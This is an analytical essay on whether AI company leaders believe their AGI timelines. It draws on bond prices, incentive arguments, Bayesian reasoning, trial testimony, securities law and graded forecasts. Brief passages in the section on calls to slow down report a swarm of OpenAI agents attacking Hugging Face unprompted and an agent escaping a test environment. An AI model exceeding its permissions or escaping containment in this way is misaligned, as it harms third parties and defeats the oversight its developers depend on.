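Chow and colleagues trust market prices partly because traders have sometimes worked out what the public did not know. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred from the share prices that the bombs used lithium, a fact that was secret at the time.

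The comparison with AGI is fairly loose. Some people in 1954 knew what the bombs contained, whereas nobody knows what AGI would do to economic growth in the 2030s. A few of those people, or their suppliers, could also have moved the price of a small company's shares. Researchers at AI companies may know that a breakthrough is near, but even wealthy ones own little compared with the roughly $17 trillion of US government bonds that private investors held when Chow and colleagues wrote. Prices could stay wrong for a long time if the few people who expect AGI can't trade enough to move them.

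They would also find the bet uncomfortable. Someone who expected real rates to soar could borrow long-term inflation-protected bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply later. Chow and colleagues calculate that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of one fund of such bonds by about 60%. Meanwhile, she would have to pay the interest on the borrowed bonds. If rates fell first, her losses might force her to end the bet before they rose, and a fund manager's clients might leave even sooner.

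The winnings from a bet on AGI may also arrive when they are least useful, since they would matter less if AGI made everyone rich and not at all if it killed everyone. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing money to spend now, which works even if the market never corrects itself. But few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the rate the US government pays.

Anyone who made the bet at the end of 2022 has probably done well. By August 2026, the 30-year real rate had risen by about 1.4 percentage points, enough to cut the fund's value by roughly 28%. But the bet would have paid just as much if government deficits had caused the whole rise, so its success doesn't show that the market has come to expect AGI.

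Growth also raises interest rates only if people value extra money less once they are richer. AGI might lead to new goods that people badly want, such as an expensive treatment for ageing, and they might save more now to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that such goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, although a risk of extinction would still push rates up.

Finally, the test is about growth, and AGI might not raise it to 30%. Machines could do most office work while construction, energy supply and regulation still limited growth. In a 2023 survey cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% of European economists expected AI to raise global growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, and the other 36% expected no change. If investors think the same way, they could expect AGI in OpenAI's sense within a few years, and real rates would be only two or three percentage points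 higher than without it. An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of heavy government borrowing.

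## Are the leaders deceiving investors?

Bond prices suggest that few investors expect AGI to transform the economy within the next few years. The leaders of AI companies may privately agree. If they are deceiving investors, they say AGI is near because saying so brings in money, and they either don't believe it or don't care whether it is true.

### The case for deception

The argument that leaders are deceiving investors usually starts from incentives. Critics in online debates about AI have argued since at least 2019 that predicting success soon attracts more funding than predicting it later. A leader asking for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth that much, and an AI project is worth more if success is close. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later chose his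 Human Brain Project for a programme worth about €1 billion, but no one had simulated a human brain by the end of 2019.

Fear of a rival can also lead companies and governments to spend more. When Japan began a large state AI programme in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department started its own programme. Ten years later, the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government money.

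These cases show that funders reward bold forecasts, but Markram may well have believed his. Many people who make the incentive argument do not allege conscious lying either. They think people come to believe what is profitable for them to believe, which would make the leaders overconfident rather than dishonest.

In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant (2024) traces OpenAI's use of the term AGI. The company made AGI its official goal in its charter of April 2018. In February 2019 it let reporters try a text generator that it was withholding from the public as too dangerous, and the story brought it more attention than anything since its founding. A month later it opened itself to investors, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's announcement described an AGI with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Merchant concludes that OpenAI talks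 about AGI mostly at key moments in its fundraising, or when it wants to remind journalists what is at stake.

That pattern is hard to test. Eleven months passed between the charter and the opening to investors, and the second half of the claim could cover almost any public statement. OpenAI has also raised money roughly once a year since 2023, so a random date has about an even chance of falling within three months of a round. To show that fundraising drives the predictions, someone would have to compare how often leaders predict AGI near a round and at other times.

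*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain how such promises survive for years. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check it now. Promoters can present AGI as near when they want investment and as distant when someone asks for results. Belsunces Gonçalves says shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but the paper quotes only a handful of forecasts and does not systematically compare them with funding dates. Some forecasts are also easier to check than the theory suggests, since Musk's date has passed and Hassabis's latest range ends in late 2029.

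In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call the term AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions suit the finances of whoever is using it. They quote Son, who said AGI was coming "very, very soon" at a January 2025 press conference with President Trump about a huge investment in data centres. They argue that the vagueness lets executives collect billions while avoiding accountability.

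Their criticism of the definitions holds up better than their description of the technology. They wrote that chatbots were proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, and that AGI did not refer to any imminent technology. Since then, even sceptics have had to take notice of what these systems can do. One of them, the journalist Alex Shultz, admits in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (2026) that AI's part in solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics made him waver.

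### Lying and indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying, which is saying something you believe is false, from bullshit, which is speaking without caring whether what you say is true, as long as it has the right effect. Leaders could be deceiving investors in either way, but the two accusations need different evidence. To show that Altman lied about AGI, a critic needs some sign that he privately thought it was far off. A critic could show that he was indifferent to the truth by finding that his statements changed with his audience and not with the evidence.

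Hanna and Bender's complaint fits indifference to the truth better than lying. If "AGI" has no settled meaning, then "AGI is near" is too vague to be false, and a speaker can hardly disbelieve it. Merchant does not allege lying either. He sees no reason to doubt that Altman was serious in 2019 when he said OpenAI would ask its AI how to repay investors. Merchant also thinks many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks of AI, but he calls their beliefs "immaterial" because talk of the risks helps sell the product regardless.

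There is some evidence that Altman adapts what he says. He claimed that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then took it back within days. He has also said that AGI could arrive and the world would carry on in mostly the same way, which Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts with Altman's assurances to investors that returns would follow once the technology was built. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could profit from AGI in a world that had otherwise changed little, but the first makes AGI sound less valuable than the second does.

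A term chosen to appeal to funders can still describe a sincere aim. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956, but he spent the rest of his career working on artificial intelligence.

### How much an interested forecast is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and then hears a chief executive who is raising money say that it is. The executive might say this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because the executive wants investors' money either way. In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be near in 200, and the executive would say so in 190 of them. The executive would also say so in 640 of the 800 situations in which AGI was not near. AGI would therefore be near in 190 of the 830 situations in which the listener heard the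 claim, or about 23%, so the claim should raise her estimate by only about three percentage points.

Now suppose she hears the same forecast from an expert with nothing to gain, who would say "soon" 80% of the time if AGI were near and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert would say it in 160 of the 200 cases where AGI is near and in 160 of the 800 where it is not, so her estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.

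With these numbers, the chief executive's statements are much stronger evidence when they go against his interest. If he said that AGI was far off, her estimate should fall to about 6%, as it would if the expert said so. Altman's concession that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs is therefore better evidence than his claim to have nearly built it.

Agreement among leaders is weaker evidence than it seems. Their statements are not independent, because they compete for the same investors and a leader who gave a much later date than the others might find it harder to raise money. Even if five chief executives each decided independently what to say and all said "soon", her estimate would rise only from 20% to 37%, much less than one disinterested expert would raise it.

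The result depends most on the 0.8, the probability that the executive would say "soon" even if it were false. At 0.5, his forecast would raise the investor's estimate to 32%, and at 0.95 it would leave her estimate unchanged. His motive doesn't affect the calculation. A liar, an indifferent speaker and a sincere enthusiast could all have the same 0.8, so she can discount the forecast without deciding which of them he is. The difference does matter for everything else he says, because someone who lies about AGI might also lie about revenue or safety tests.

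### Do people who need money give earlier dates?

If fundraising drives the forecasts, people who need investors should give earlier dates than people who don't. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's profits, and most academics have no AI company to finance. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the researchers' answer with forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves collected.

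| Forecaster | Financial position at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | Start-up that needed investors | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 |
| Grace's conference researchers, 2023 | Many at universities | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Altman, September 2024 | About to close a $6.6 billion round | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Company dependent on investors | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
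| Hassabis, June 2025 | Funded by Google | AGI starting to arrive in 2030 |

Amodei, who needed investors, gave the earliest date, Hassabis gave a later one and the researchers gave the latest, as the critics would expect. But they were forecasting different things, and the researchers' target was among the hardest, which could also explain the order. Altman's forecast does not fit the pattern well. Two thousand days from September 2024 is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. He was closing a huge funding round, yet his date was no earlier than Hassabis's, though he was forecasting something beyond AGI.

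The order could also have other causes. People who think AGI is near are more likely to start a company to build it, and people who doubt it are more likely to stay at a university. In that case, belief leads to fundraising rather than the other way round. Another possible cause is that staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else.

A better test is to follow one person as their finances change. Legg made his forecast when DeepMind was a young company looking for money. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Hassabis had no new need for outside investors in 2025 and 2026, but his date moved several years earlier, close to the dates of people who did need them. Google does have a financial interest in AI, since it sells AI, has borrowed heavily for data centres and owns part of Anthropic. Still, these two cases suggest that a leader's date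 doesn't depend mainly on whether they need investors.

The researchers' 2023 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before, and it is now old. Some of the people who predict the earliest dates have given up a financial interest in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. In 2025 he and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within about three years. He now runs a non-profit that warns about AI, so he still benefits if people take the danger seriously, but not in the way a shareholder does.

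Entrepreneurs can also profit from doubt. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He now runs a $3 billion company trying a different approach.

### What the leaders have said in private

Much of the evidence about Amodei's private beliefs comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated how to reduce the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had no AI shares to sell.

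Amodei took the same view in 2017, when he worked on safety at OpenAI. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped AI developers would cooperate. According to the New Yorker, he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

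Altman's early statements also match his public warnings. Merchant quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. The public did not see this email, but it may not show what Altman privately believed. He was asking Musk to help start a laboratory, and Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat".

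Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, made more documents public. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a 2017 journal entry by Brockman, whose stake is now worth almost $30 billion: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

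The journal is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, and Musk's lawyers used it to suggest that he had misled their client. It does not show when he thought AGI would arrive, and someone who expected to build the most valuable technology in history might also think about getting rich. Brockman testified, according to Local News Matters, that the founders held "intense" discussions in the autumn of 2017 about raising more money to develop AGI. If his account is right, the founders discussed AGI as a goal among themselves and did not just present it as one to outsiders, though by 2026 he had strong reasons to describe it that way.

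The most damaging testimony about Altman's honesty came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Altman once told Murati the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". OpenAI's board also said Altman had not been "consistently candid" when it dismissed him for a few days in November 2023.

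Testimony like this is a reason to raise the 0.8 in the earlier calculation for Altman, and so to learn less from his forecasts. But it does not show that he thinks AGI is distant, since an executive who believed AGI was close might mislead a colleague about a safety review in order to reach it first.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not bear on anyone's forecasts of AGI.

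Musk's lawyers had access to emails, text messages and a private journal. They would probably have welcomed a message in which Altman or Brockman dismissed AGI as a story for investors, but the exhibits that made headlines were about money and control. This is only modest evidence that the leaders were not lying, because people who knew a forecast was false might never write that down. It is even weaker evidence that they were not indifferent, since someone who does not care whether AGI is near has no secret opinion to record.

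### What the law allows

US law punishes some false forecasts but leaves a lot of room for optimism. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private funding rounds as well as listed shares. An investor who sues under it must show that the seller knowingly made a false or misleading statement about something that mattered. Lower courts also accept recklessness, meaning extreme indifference to the truth.

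Most successful fraud cases are about existing facts. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, went to prison after telling investors that her machines could already do things they could not. Altman's remark that the world is "on the eve of the singularity", by contrast, is vague optimism, which courts call puffery and assume no reasonable investor would rely on. The vagueness that Hanna and Bender complain about therefore also protects the speaker in court.

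More specific opinions carry more legal risk. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that an opinion in a share offering can be unlawful if the speaker does not hold it, or if leaving out certain facts makes it misleading. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. An investor who sued over a statement like that would have to show that Altman was not confident or had concealed a serious reason for doubt.

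In 1995, Congress gave listed companies extra protection from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company is generally safe if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they can prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Proving that the speaker did not care whether it was true is not enough. The regulator can still bring its own case.

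The protection does not cover initial public offerings or companies that do not yet file public reports, so Anthropic did not have it for its prospectus and OpenAI does not have it now. Judges may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings. Buyers can sue over a serious misstatement in a prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Public remarks around the time of a listing can also break the rules on promoting shares. In 2004 Google added a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because of concern that the interview had done so.

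If AI leaders had been inventing their claims, they should have become much more cautious once buyers could sue so easily. Anthropic's prospectus partly passes this test. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. On this point, the company made much the same claim to investors, with full legal liability, that its chief executive had made without it.

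The amendment matches Amodei's public statements less closely on AGI itself. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that there was "a very strong chance" that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners would arrive within a few years. The amendment's statement is about faster progress, which could happen long before then, and it is qualified by "may". Lawyers also favor including warnings, because investors sue when a company hides a danger but rarely because a danger it warned about never appeared. The amendment is good evidence that Anthropic takes rapid progress seriously, but it does not legally commit the company to Amodei's dates.

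### Warnings as advertising

AI leaders also say that their technology could be catastrophic, and critics see these warnings as a sales pitch too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. According to Merchant, such warnings could help sales because managers who want to save on labour will find a product more attractive if it may be all-powerful. OpenAI's refusal to release its text generator in 2019 made the company look powerful and responsible, weeks before it opened itself to investors.

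Warnings of extinction may be especially unlikely to deter shareholders. Extinction would make their other assets worthless too, so they can ignore the danger and focus on the power it implies. But customers, regulators and judges also hear the warnings, which could lead to the lawsuits and political backlash that Anthropic's prospectus mentions. A company that wanted to advertise the power of its AI could do so with less risk by publishing test results.

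Other critics think the aim is favourable regulation. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A company with billions in revenue could pay for expensive, legally required safety tests more easily than a new company could. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that Altman has sold a remedy through a separate venture, Worldcoin, which offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI.

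### The calls to slow down

The charge intensified in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI progress. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

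Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

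On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

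Both proposals were conveniently timed. Amodei's essay appeared about six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, and Altman and Brockman's appeared while OpenAI was preparing to list. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions racing to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

Anthropic's accounts show what he could mean. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and made an operating loss of $693 million. If every developer had agreed to cut this spending by a quarter, Anthropic would have saved about $2.4 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.7 billion, provided it lost no sales. Shareholders in all the companies might welcome such an agreement.

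The saving could be much smaller in practice, because much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed. The company needs rapid growth to pay that bill, so an agreement strict enough to delay better models could ruin it. A weaker agreement might help shareholders, but neither proposal is detailed enough to show which kind its supporters want.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise any part that got in its way. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the government behind them. Evaluators who earned a fraction of what the Anthropic staff beside them earned would soon apply for jobs there. Karpf's separate summary,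 *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

The listing is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei says that if careful companies stepped back, less careful ones or authoritarian states would build the technology instead. Someone who believed that would want Anthropic to be rich, and would prefer a joint slowdown to a unilateral one. An executive who only wanted to protect his lead would also prefer a joint slowdown, so we can infer little about Amodei's motive from his request for one.

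A sacrifice that a company makes alone is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic gives up little by inviting evaluators. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. If accurate, this is the most persuasive act of restraint in either proposal, but the account is OpenAI's own.

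### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander replied to these critics in October 2026. He thinks the warnings are clearly not a plot to raise share prices, distract the public from other harms or capture regulation, and he gives three arguments.

His first point is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%.

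The second argument is that the leaders held these fears before they had AI companies, as Amodei's 2013 discussion shows. Merchant's own chronology supports this for Altman and Musk, who both warned about AI before OpenAI existed. The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's bitter dispute with the US government partly supports this, since outspoken concern about safety has not reliably won the company allies in government.

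Together, these arguments strongly counter the claim that companies invented the danger to sell shares. They are weaker against Merchant's version, because a company can profit from a warning it believes. They also do not show that companies choose the timing and wording of their warnings innocently, or that the rules they propose would be fair to smaller rivals. The survey dates from 2024, and academics are not completely disinterested, since fields seen as important tend to attract more research grants.

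The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns danger, while investors are buying partly on predictions of when AGI will arrive. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and not expect AGI until 2060. Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey did not on the whole expect machines to surpass people at everything until the 2040s, but many were still worried. Amodei's concern in 2013 is also compatible with any timeline. He could have sincerely feared superintelligence for years and yet, when he needed money, exaggerated how soon it would come.

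Some of the warnings do have dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, said the people building these systems earnestly believe that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. AI could hardly do this without being extremely capable, so both statements imply that such AI might arrive soon. They are better evidence than a chief executive's speech, because Coxon had no obvious financial reason to make his statement, and Hubinger was publicly admitting that his employer had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Shultz questions how much Coxon could have learned, since Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months.

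But their claims are much weaker than their leaders' forecasts, such as Amodei's "very strong chance" of powerful AI within a few years. Someone who sees a 12% chance of extinction from AI within ten years must think there is at least a 12% chance of AI that could cause it in that time, but could consistently think such AI will probably take longer.

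## Are they sincere but overconfident?

A leader can believe every date he gives and still be more confident than the evidence warrants. Wanting to raise money may contribute to that overconfidence, but even without that motive, honest leaders might forecast early dates because of how people come to run AI companies.

### How honest forecasts come out early

Suppose AGI is ten years away, and 1,000 researchers each make an honest estimate. Their estimates range evenly from one year to 19, so the average is correct. Someone who expects to wait 15 years has little reason to start a company now, so only those who expect AGI within four years do. There are about 170 of them, and on average they expect it in two and a half years. If investors then back the ten most optimistic, those ten expect AGI in little more than a year on average. The people running the companies are then almost nine years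 too early, even though every estimate was honest.

The real process is much less tidy, but it probably works in the same direction. Fortune (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, as suggesting that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that invest heavily in them.

An executive who asks colleagues whether AGI is near will therefore tend to hear that it is. Their agreement can feel like confirmation, although many joined because they already believed it. In an online discussion of Benjamin Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader would not treat chief executives' forecasts as serious data but would count what workers said off the record. Speaking off the record removes the motive to impress investors, but those workers still chose to join. Many also own shares,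 and someone whose savings depend on AGI may check bad news more carefully than good news without saying anything false.

People can also easily expect AGI too soon because it requires many abilities at once. If each of ten abilities has an independent 90% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. A researcher who has watched AI master programming may think each remaining ability is likely to arrive soon and still underestimate how long the slowest will take.

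These are reasons to suspect the forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. People who saw early that language models would keep improving were more likely to found AI companies, so the optimists may understand the technology better. The accuracy of their past forecasts is a better guide to their reliability than these reasons for suspicion.

### How to score a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common way to score this is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

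Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of each of ten events, and only five happen. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is 0.41. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. If nine of the events had happened, the confident forecaster would have scored 0.09.

The leaders rarely give probabilities, so nobody can score most of their forecasts this way. Even a long record is hard to judge without them. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 fully correct, or 48%. That rate would show overconfidence if the forecasters had been 90% sure of each prediction, but good calibration if they had been 50% sure.

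A short record makes it harder to tell whether a leader is overconfident. If a leader makes five forecasts, is 70% sure of each, and gets two right, the leader could be calibrated but unlucky, or overconfident. A calibrated forecaster would get exactly two right about 13% of the time. An overconfident one, whose forecasts come true 40% of the time, would do so about 35% of the time. An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should end up only about 72% sure that the leader is overconfident. The observer should be even less sure if all five forecasts depend on the same thing, such as how fast language models improve, because they will tend to succeed or fail together.

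The available record is also biased against optimists, because forecasts with early dates come due first. By 2026 we can check a forecast of AGI for 2025 but not one for 2050. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly blog series that collects and grades forecasts, found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. It also notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists.

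### Eight forecasts with deadlines

The table includes forecasts that failed, came true or were too cautious. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed by years |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Two or three years to a model that resembles a well-educated person in conversation | August 2026 | Came true |
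| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed, but by less than five months at Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | 2026 | Roughly right |
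| Julian Schrittwieser, researcher at Anthropic, 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Came true for many software tasks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Much too cautious |

Musk has by far the longest record. Between 2013 and 2023 he made about two dozen dated predictions about self-driving Teslas, and nearly all were too early. So many errors in one direction are hard to blame on bad luck. Tesla did begin selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car. By November 2026 its cars were running without supervisors in eight cities in Texas and Florida. That January, Musk had predicted dozens of major cities by the end of the year.

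It would be unfair to judge the other leaders by Musk, and Amodei's record is more mixed. He made his forecast about code in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Six months later, AI was writing far less than 90% of the software industry's code, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered the more charitable reading that he had meant only his own company. It found that after seven months AI perhaps wrote a majority of Anthropic's code, and 90% in some teams.

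Fortune (2026) reported that by late January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic was saying AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, hoping to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded in March 2026 that AI might by then be writing 90% of all new lines of code. It still found Amodei's remark too facile. Lines of code are a poor measure of a programmer's work because someone has to decide what the program should do, and Amodei had said in the same speech that people would keep doing that for a while.

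Amodei's larger forecast is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him saying at Davos that AI would surpass almost everyone at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". Two months later, Anthropic gave the US government a narrower window for powerful AI, "late 2026 or early 2027", which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted at the time. Only a few months of that window remain. AI has arguably met the standard in mathematics, but even the best agents cannot complete most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index on their own. Anthropic will therefore probably miss its date, though Amodei's forecast has another year to run.

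On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a good record for forecasts made ten years ahead, but an error of a year or two is as long as the whole period covered by a forecast of "1–2 years".

### Who has been closest on capabilities?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

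Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Each problem carries a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that forecast is about a 6% chance each year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

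Todd has an interest in the result, since his 2025 essay argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He also chose a period of unusually fast progress, and one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once. But he criticises his own forecasts too. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

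People who expected fast progress did well in a separate survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed forecasts from 421 people. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a programming test (88% forecast, about 81% actual). However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence of being right about AGI.

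*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost any other published forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. They were grading their own forecast, and the result depends on which measures they include. Even so, the scenario has been somewhat too fast, like the leaders' forecasts. Kokotajlo had put his OpenAI shares at risk when he left, so it is hard to attribute his error to money. He may share the leaders' optimism simply because he has a similar view of the technology.

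### What the sceptics got wrong

Some sceptics were far more confident than any of the leaders. In October 2025 one of them argued in an online forum that the chance of AGI within seven years was well below 0.1%. The argument relied partly on the failures of AI systems at the time, so readers can check some of its premises a year later.

One was that language models had never produced a new scientific idea, despite all the text they had generated. The results in mathematics show that this is no longer true. Another was that there was too little training data for them to improve quickly at tasks that require action, such as using a computer. But according to Epoch AI, scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over 2025. AI systems also now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

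The sceptic also cited a METR study in which AI assistants made experienced programmers 19% slower. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 4% and 20% faster, and METR thought this was an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast. The *Timelines Update* calls this a likely exaggeration, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was about a twofold speedup.

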